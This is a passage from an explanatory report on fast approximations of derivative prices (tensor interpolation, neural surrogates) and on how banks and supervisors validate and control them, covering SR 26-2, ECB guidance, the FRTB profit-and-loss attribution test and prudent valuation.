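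Tensor methods delay the explosion by computing only a small part of the grid. Glau, Kressner and Statti (2019), in *Low-rank tensor approximation for Chebyshev interpolation in parametric option pricing*, write the price at each node as a product of small matrices, one for each input:

P(i₁, …, i_d) = U₁(i₁)·U₂(i₂)·…·U_d(i_d).

If the matrices are at most r by r, the table takes about d·n·r² numbers instead of nᵈ. The program prices a sample of nodes, fits the matrices to them and tests the fit on other nodes, adding more nodes until the error is small enough. The error is then no longer guaranteed at every point, because the fit, like a network's, has been tested only on a sample.

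For American puts in the Heston model with five varying inputs, 5% of the 161,051 nodes were enough to reproduce the full table with a relative error of about 0.003%. The finished interpolant was 75 times as fast as the equation solver, and building it took about as long as computing 10,000 prices directly.

Glau and colleagues also priced options on baskets of up to 25 assets. They needed prices at only 4,023 of about 10²¹ nodes, and report a break-even point of about 500 prices. That figure is too favourable because the direct method used ten times as many paths as the node prices. It also drew new random numbers for every price, while the node prices shared one set. If a direct price took no more computing time than a node price, the break-even point would be at least 4,023 prices.

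The 25-asset problem was also easier than it sounds. The strike was 1, and each asset's starting price ranged from 1 to 1.5, so a typical basket started at about 1.25. With 25 uncorrelated assets and three months to expiry, the basket's standard deviation was about 0.025, so the option was almost certain to pay out and its price was almost exactly the average asset price minus the strike. A linear function of 25 inputs is easy to compress, and the test is weak evidence about baskets near the strike.

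*STN-GPR* (Gribben, Allende and colleagues, 2026) used a tensor method to price options on baskets of five assets, with the strike, interest rate and maturity also varying. The method had a lower test error than an ordinary Gaussian process and took less time to train. For American basket options, whose training prices came from simulation, generating the training data took most of the run time.

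### A direct comparison

*Symbol-based residual certification of reduced and neural surrogates for tempered-fractional CGMY pricing* (Damircheli, 2026) compares neural networks with a faster equation solver, called a reduced model, for pricing under the CGMY model, in which the asset price moves by jumps. The model's four parameters vary, as do the interest rate and the maturity. The reduced model represents each solution as a weighted combination of 80 precomputed shapes, so it has 80 unknowns instead of about 1,000. The networks predict the weights of such a combination directly.

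Damircheli checks each answer without computing the correct price. The method substitutes the approximate prices into the full solver's equations and measures the mismatch. This mismatch, scaled by a constant that depends on the model parameters, bounds the distance from the full solver's answer. The check is done separately for each input, so it also works outside the range used to build the approximation.

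The reduced model, including its check, took 3% of the time of a full solution, and the least compute-intensive form of the check was conclusive in 99.8% of 10,000 cases. In the 414 cases with a reference solution, 264 of which lay outside the parameter range, the check never accepted a price that was wrong by more than the one-cent tolerance. The networks' errors were at least 46 times the tolerance, and the check rejected all their answers. Damircheli's networks had to reproduce the whole evolution of the price through time, so their failure does not rule out an accurate network that returns only today's price. The bound measures the difference from the solver's result, which has its own error.

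### Choosing a method

A faster reference pricer is the first alternative to consider, because it avoids the approximation. Fourier methods price European options quickly in the Heston and CGMY models, and Damircheli uses one to check the solver. For other contracts, better variance reduction, fewer paths or more processors may be enough if the bank needs thousands of distinct valuations a day rather than millions.

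Interpolation suits smooth prices with up to about five or six varying inputs. It is particularly useful when each trade needs its own approximation, because a network would have to save enough computing time on that trade alone to make up for generating its training data. If the price has a kink at a known place, such as a barrier, the developer can build a separate polynomial on each side.

A network makes sense when many inputs vary, the reference pricer is slow and the bank will reuse the surrogate for a very large number of valuations. The 11-parameter rough Bergomi model meets these conditions. Simulating Horvath and colleagues' 80,000 surfaces at half a second each takes about 11 hours. A direct calibration needs about 600 surfaces, so generating the data takes as long as about 130 direct calibrations.

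## How banks validate and control learned pricers

A bank has to validate a learned pricer before using it and keep checking it afterwards. Staff who did not build the network do this initial validation. Few banks publish their validation reports, so the public evidence is mainly supervisors' expectations and researchers' proposals.

### Why a surrogate is easier to validate

Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2023), in *Black-Box Model Risk in Finance*, distinguish networks that speed up an existing pricing model from networks that replace it. They argue that a network used only as a numerical tool typically adds little model risk, because other methods can verify its results. For example, after calibrating with a surrogate, the bank can use an equation solver or a simulation to reprice the quoted options at the fitted parameters.

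The argument is sound, but the check covers only the options and parameters tested. The two Heston parameter sets that give nearly the same one-year smile would both pass, and the check does not test the Greeks. Its main advantage is that the validator can repeat it and get an answer at any input, however unusual.

A network fitted to market quotes has no reference pricer to check it against. Its validator can test it on held-out quotes and later dates and look for arbitrage, but none of these checks gives the correct price of an option that does not trade. Two networks trained on the same quotes from different random starting weights may also disagree on prices between those quotes, and the validator has no reference price to show which is closer to correct.

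Cohen, Snow and Szpruch describe further risks that come with market data. Only one history of the market exists, and it may contain few crises. Carelessly splitting the data by date lets future information into training. The market can also change after training. Traditional models have these problems too, but a network fitted to data depends on that data much more heavily.

Comparing market-fitted networks with a simple rule is therefore especially useful. The chapter cites a study by Ruf and Wang that tested a rule of hedging calls with 0.9 times the Black-Scholes delta and puts with 1.1 times. The rule did better than 14 of 16 models on one-day hedges, including all the supervised neural networks, and better than every model on two-day hedges. The study covered single periods without trading costs, so it does not show how the models would do over the life of an option.

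### What supervisors expect

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the US guidance on model risk since 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter for smaller banks with many complex models.

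The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. Both kinds of learned pricer appear to fit this definition. The principles cover AI models except generative and agentic ones, which the agencies exclude as new and fast-changing but do not define. It is therefore somewhat unclear whether the principles cover networks that generate future volatility surfaces, although the agencies probably had chatbots and similar systems in mind.

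According to the agencies, validation "evaluates whether models perform as expected" and should establish how far a bank can rely on each model and what its limitations are. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes a bank use a model before validation, the bank should consider extra controls, such as limits on use. One part of validation, outcomes analysis, "compares model outputs to corresponding real-world outcomes". This suits a market-fitted network, whose prices the bank can compare with later quotes. Comparing a surrogate with its reference pricer fits better under another part, conceptual soundness, where the agencies mention "benchmarking to other models". Ongoing monitoring evaluates "the extent to which a model is performing as expected" as products, clients and markets change.

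The guidance is not enforceable by itself. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor model risk management.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out five principles for model risk management in *SS1/23* (2023). They cover model identification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures that reduce model risk. The principles apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA's April 2026 amendments, *LIAF01/26*, clarify that a bank need not meet these expectations to get that permission. A bank has 12 months to comply after receiving its first permission.

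The European Central Bank's guide to internal models (ECB, 2025) explains how the ECB assesses the models that euro-area banks use to calculate capital requirements. The guide covers surrogates in the risk engine, the system that revalues the bank's positions in risk scenarios, but not those that traders use only for quotes. The ECB expects validation before first use and every year afterwards. For machine learning, it also expects validators to assess whether the model's complexity is justified and how much the results depend on design choices and on randomness in training.

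The ECB and the US agencies differ on who should validate models. The ECB expects large banks to have separate units for development and validation, and allows separate staff within one unit only at small banks. The US agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank is organised.

The ECB expectations most relevant to surrogates concern the pricing functions in a bank's risk engine. The bank should keep an inventory that matches each function, including settings such as the number of simulation paths, with the one used for its daily profit figures. It should score each match green, amber or red, and an independent unit should review the inventory at least once a year. If the risk engine uses a different pricing method, the bank should validate the difference at the start and regularly afterwards. A red score should lead to an improvement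 plan.

In June 2026 the ECB (2026) removed material on credit risk from the guide and stressed that its supervisory guides create no legal obligations. *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, reports that the expectations on machine learning remain.

### Checks before first use

The US agencies recommend that model development begin with a clear statement of purpose. For a surrogate, this should name the contracts it prices, the reference pricer and its settings, and the range of every input. The ranges should cover intermediate quantities that the program computes, such as the starting value that left its range in the July 2016 calibration. The purpose also determines how much error is acceptable. A surrogate used to guide an optimiser can have larger errors than one used to set customer prices, provided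 the bank reprices the final fit with the reference pricer.

The validator then compares the surrogate with the reference pricer on inputs that the developer did not use to train the network or choose its design. The ECB asks for this separation and for tests on data from a later period. A surrogate is better tested on two samples, because good results on one do not guarantee good results on the other. The first should cover the training domain evenly, and the second should consist of inputs that the bank actually meets, such as last year's calibrated parameters and its current stress scenarios.

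The reference pricer needs checking too. For example, a validator who relied on the equation solver in the catastrophe-bond study would have rejected a good network. Pricing a few cases with a second, independent method reveals such mistakes.

Precise reference prices take many simulation paths, but the surrogate itself can reduce the number. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch describe work by Sabate-Vidales and co-authors that uses a network to remove noise from a simulation without adding the network's own bias. With zero interest rates, the price estimate is the average over paths of

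payoff − Σₜ Δ̂ₜ · (Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ),

where Δ̂ₜ is the network's delta on day t and S the asset price. The sum is the gain from hedging with that delta. In the pricing model the asset has no tendency to rise or fall, so these gains average zero even if the deltas are wrong. Bad deltas only leave more noise. For the one-month call struck at 100, daily hedging cuts the standard deviation per path from about $3.40 to about 45 cents. A thousand paths then give a standard error of 1.4 cents, which would take a plain simulation about 60,000 paths. The saving is smaller in models where volatility has random moves of its own, unless the hedge also includes options.

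Random samples can miss the network's worst errors, which an optimiser may then find during calibration. The validator can search for them by starting from the worst cases in the sample, changing the inputs slightly, keeping any change that increases the error, and repeating. Ten thousand steps at half a second per reference valuation take 83 minutes. The search will also favour cases where simulation noise is large. If the noise in each test price has a standard error of 0.02 volatility points, the largest noise error among 32,768 prices is typically about 0.08 points. The validator should therefore reprice the worst cases with new random numbers before attributing their errors to the network.

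This search resembles the adversarial testing that Cohen, Snow and Szpruch discuss, in which the tester chooses inputs to make a system fail. It remains a research proposal, because public documents do not show whether banks use it on pricing networks.

Validators next test the pricer's Greeks and check its prices for arbitrage. The violation measures described earlier apply directly, but the tests should cover every strike that downstream programs use, such as the fine grid behind a local volatility model. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch give the example of a bank that trains a network separately for each strike and maturity and, as a result, offers customers prices that contain arbitrage. SR 26-2 leaves the choice of tests to each bank, so the detailed methods come mostly from research papers.

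Simulated Greeks can be too noisy to check a surrogate against. Suppose the validator estimates the delta of the one-month call by simulating its price at asset prices of 99 and 101, and each price has a standard error of 1.4 cents. If the two simulations use separate random numbers, the estimated delta has a standard error of about 0.01, almost as large as the 0.013 error that the one-cent ripple causes. Using the same random numbers for both cancels most of the noise.

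The ECB also expects banks to use explainability techniques when they validate machine-learning models, and to review those techniques at least once a year. The Shapley values discussed under calibration are one such technique. They can help find the cause of a surrogate's error, but the comparison with the reference pricer measures the error.

### Controls in daily use

Once the surrogate is in use, a program can compare every input with the domain and send those outside it to the reference pricer. The section on inputs outside the training range describes how to detect them. Researchers have proposed this fallback, but it is not publicly known whether banks run it automatically for neural networks.

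Falling back on the reference pricer may be too slow on the days the bank needs it most. Suppose a bank makes 100,000 valuations a day, and the reference pricer takes half a second for each. If 1% of the inputs fall outside the domain, the fallback takes about eight minutes on one machine. If a market crash pushes all of them outside, it takes almost 14 hours. The bank therefore needs spare computing capacity, or a list of the positions to revalue first.

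Switching between the surrogate and the reference pricer during a calibration also makes the price jump at the edge of the surrogate's domain, by the size of its error there. A gradient-based optimiser can stop at this jump. It is safer to keep the search inside the domain, reprice the final fit with the reference pricer, and investigate any fit that ends at the edge.

Checking a sample of positions each day can detect errors that appear after the initial validation. If 1% of a book's positions have errors above the tolerance, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At half a second each, the 300 reference valuations take two and a half minutes. Many positions depend on the same fitted parameters, so their errors are not independent, and the sample should also cover every set of parameters fitted that day.

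Supervisors ask for regular monitoring but leave the details to banks. The daily sample is a proposal, but the ECB may require banks to run a related check. In that check, a bank recalculates its daily profit on unchanged positions with the risk engine's pricing functions, using market data as close as possible to the front office's. Most of the remaining difference from the front office's profit comes from the pricing functions, including any surrogate.

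The ECB's guidance on controls is most detailed for retraining. It says banks should define in advance which updates count as model changes and which count as maintenance. They should prevent material changes from taking effect automatically and check whether a series of small updates adds up to a material one. They should also keep the records needed to reproduce the network, including the random seeds and, in some cases, the order of the training examples.

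A new network also needs new test cases. If the developer compares 20 candidates on one test set and keeps the best, its error on that set is probably lower than its error on new cases. The ECB's demand for independent test data addresses this in principle, but a bank that retrains every month has to generate a new test set each time.

The book's value can also jump on the day a new network replaces the old one. On a million of the two-year calls described earlier, a shift of 0.05 volatility points changes the value by $28,000 even if the market doesn't move. If the bank values the book with both networks that day, it can report the difference separately from trading profit.

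### The profit-and-loss attribution test

Approximation error in a risk engine can directly affect a bank's capital requirement. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a trading desk may use the bank's own model to calculate its requirement only if the model's daily results stay close to those of the front office.

The bank calculates the front-office result by revaluing the previous day's closing positions with today's market data, using the same pricing models as for its reported daily profit. The risk engine calculates a separate result for the same desk with its own valuation methods and risk factors. The test compares the two daily results over the latest 250 trading days.

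One statistic is the Spearman correlation. The bank ranks the days from worst result to best in each series and correlates the two sets of ranks. The other is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which compares the share of days in each series with a result at or below a given amount and takes the largest gap across all amounts.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Consequence |
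|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80, and | below 0.09 | The desk may use the model |
| Amber | all other cases | all other cases | Capital surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | The desk must use the regulators' standard formula |

The following example has only five days, with results in thousands of dollars.

| Day | Front office | Rank | Risk engine | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
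| 1 | 60 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| 2 | −40 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 150 | 5 | 130 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | −10 | 2 |
| 5 | −120 | 1 | −100 | 1 |

The ranks differ by one on days 2 and 4. Without ties, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6·2/(5·24) = 0.90,

where d is the difference in rank and n the number of days. For the distance, consider the amount 5. Two of the five front-office results are at or below it, against three of the risk engine's, a gap of 0.2. No other amount gives a larger gap. The correlation would be in the green zone and the distance in the red one, but with five days the distance can only be a multiple of 0.2. With 250 days, it moves in steps of 0.004.

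The two statistics detect different errors. If a risk engine halves every gain and loss, the ranks are unchanged and the correlation is exactly 1. But if the front-office results follow a normal distribution, the distance is about 0.16, which puts the desk in the red zone. Random errors that change from day to day mainly reduce the correlation. If the front-office results and the errors are normal and independent, and the errors have a standard deviation of e times that of the results, the Spearman correlation over many days is

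(6/π) · arcsin( 1/(2√(1 + e²)) ).

This falls to 0.80 when e is about 0.7, and to 0.70 when e is about 0.97. The test therefore tolerates large errors, but how large depends on how well the desk hedges.

If a desk holds unhedged one-month calls struck at 100, its daily profit and loss has a standard deviation of about 64 cents per option. Errors in the daily figure would need a standard deviation of about 46 cents, or four volatility points, to lower the correlation to 0.80. If hedging reduces the standard deviation of the daily profit and loss to 10 cents, errors of seven cents, or 0.6 volatility points, are enough. An accurate surrogate should pass in either case, but a closely hedged desk has less room for error.

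Some surrogate errors have little or no effect on the test because it compares daily changes in value. A surrogate that is always 10 cents too high still gets every daily change right. The one-cent ripple, which causes arbitrage at a strike of 115, alters the daily change by at most two cents. If the front office and the risk engine use the same surrogate, its errors appear in both series and cancel. A pass shows that the two systems agree, which is evidence of accuracy only if the front office uses a trusted pricer.

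Calibration error can also affect the test results. The Basel Committee lets a bank feed the front office's market data into the risk engine for this test, but each system must then derive its own model parameters. If the front office calibrates with a simulation and the risk engine with a surrogate, the difference between their fitted parameters remains in the results.

A separate requirement, backtesting, compares a desk's daily losses with the loss that the risk engine predicts will be exceeded on only 1% of days. The desk loses permission to use the model if its losses exceed that prediction on more than 12 days in a year. An accurate model would have two or three such days on average. A surrogate that underestimates losses in extreme scenarios could fail this test even if its errors on ordinary days are small.

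In June 2026 the European Commission adopted an act that would temporarily relax the attribution test, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026). The consultancy Iason (2026) wrote that under the draft, the test would become a monitoring tool with no direct effect on capital, because failures often have nothing to do with model defects. The Commission says the changes would apply for three years from 1 January 2027 unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Both were still reviewing the act in August 2026, according to the European Banking Authority's *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (2026).

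Other countries are further behind. The European Commission expects the UK to apply the new rules for internal models from 2028, and noted that the March 2026 US proposal gave no starting date. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that the US proposal keeps a form of the test, with each desk tested quarterly. *Basel III Endgame*, an analysis by the consultancy Onepoint, reports that the proposal drops the Spearman correlation. A test that compares only distributions would miss a risk engine that produces the right range of gains and losses on the wrong days.

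### Prudent valuation

The EU also makes banks deduct an amount from their capital for uncertainty in the values of their positions. Article 105 of its Capital Requirements Regulation sets the principle, and a delegated regulation from 2016 sets out the calculation. A bank has to find a prudent value for each position, at which it is 90% confident that it could sell or close the position. If this is lower than the value in its accounts, the bank deducts the difference from its capital. One of the adjustments covers model risk, which arises when market participants use different models or calibrations for a product without a firm market price.

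The bank prices the product with several plausible models and chooses the prudent value from the resulting range, or relies on expert judgement if this is not possible. It then adds up the model-risk adjustments and halves the total, because not all the models will be wrong in the same direction. Banks with less than €15 billion of positions at fair value may use a simpler method and deduct 0.1% of the total value of those positions.

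Suppose a bank owns a million barrier options and books them at the reference price of $1.06 each. Other plausible models give values between $1.00 and $1.10, and the bank is 90% confident of selling at $1.01 or better. The shortfall is $50,000, and halving it gives a deduction of $25,000.

Now suppose the bank books the options with a surrogate that is three cents too high, at $1.09. The accounts overstate the position by $30,000. If the bank still derives the prudent value from reference pricers, the shortfall rises to $80,000 and the deduction to $40,000, so the extra deduction offsets only half of the error. If it also uses surrogates for the other models, and all of them are three cents too high, the prudent value rises by $30,000 as well, so the deduction stays at $25,000 and offsets none of the error.

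The adjustment for model risk covers disagreement about which model is right, so it is a poor substitute for measuring surrogate error. The bank can calculate a surrogate's error against a given model and correct it. Article 105 also requires independent checks of market prices and model inputs at least monthly, but a surrogate can still misprice an option when its inputs are correct.

EU banks publish their total deduction for model risk but do not break it down by pricing model, so readers cannot tell how much, if anything, they deduct for surrogates.

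### What banks have disclosed

Most public information about neural networks in banks' pricing systems comes from the trade press and concerns valuation adjustments (XVA), which correct derivative prices for costs such as the possible default of the other party. Calculating them requires valuing a whole portfolio in many future scenarios, which makes them a natural use for fast approximations.

Danske Bank is the best-documented case. The Risk.net article *Danske quants discover speedier way to crunch XVAs* reported that the bank's front office and market risk department were testing Huge and Savine's method, and quoted Huge as expecting it to compute the bank's official numbers in 2021. That year, *How XVA quants learned to stop worrying and trust the machine* reported that traders and risk managers were already using the network, but that the bank did not yet use it for the official figures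 it gives regulators. Huge had no doubt that it would. No later public report appears to settle whether it did.

Danske's method trains a new network for each calculation, so a validator cannot approve a single set of weights, as they could for a fixed surrogate. The validator has to test the training procedure over many portfolios and market conditions, and the daily run needs an automatic check of each new network.

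Scotiabank began using a network from the start-up Riskfuel in 2020, according to the later Risk.net article. The network approximates the bank's Monte Carlo pricing models and took less than a day to train on Microsoft's cloud computers. The bank said the network made its XVA calculations faster and more accurate. A surrogate cannot correct a bias in the simulation it learns from, so accuracy probably improved because the network replaced simulations that used too few paths. The article gives no error figures.

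An outside supplier may not share its code or training data, but in SR 26-2 the US agencies still expect banks to validate and monitor such products. This is easier for a surrogate than for most bought-in models, because the bank can compare it with its own reference pricer without seeing the weights.

The same article named Barclays, Citi and HSBC among at least four large dealers exploring neural networks for derivatives valuation. Riskfuel's founder estimated that about a dozen banks were considering the technology. JP Morgan's quants, however, had decided to look for other ways to speed up XVA. Training can be a heavy burden for a dealer whose book mixes many complex products.

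Regulatory doubts also slowed adoption. In 2020 the European Banking Authority considered it "premature to consider machine learning an appropriate tool for determining capital requirements", partly because networks are hard to explain. By 2025 the ECB had published detailed expectations for machine learning in capital models, so euro-area banks now know what they would have to show. Public sources do not show which banks, if any, have approval for a capital model that uses a neural pricing surrogate, or how often surrogates in use have failed a check.
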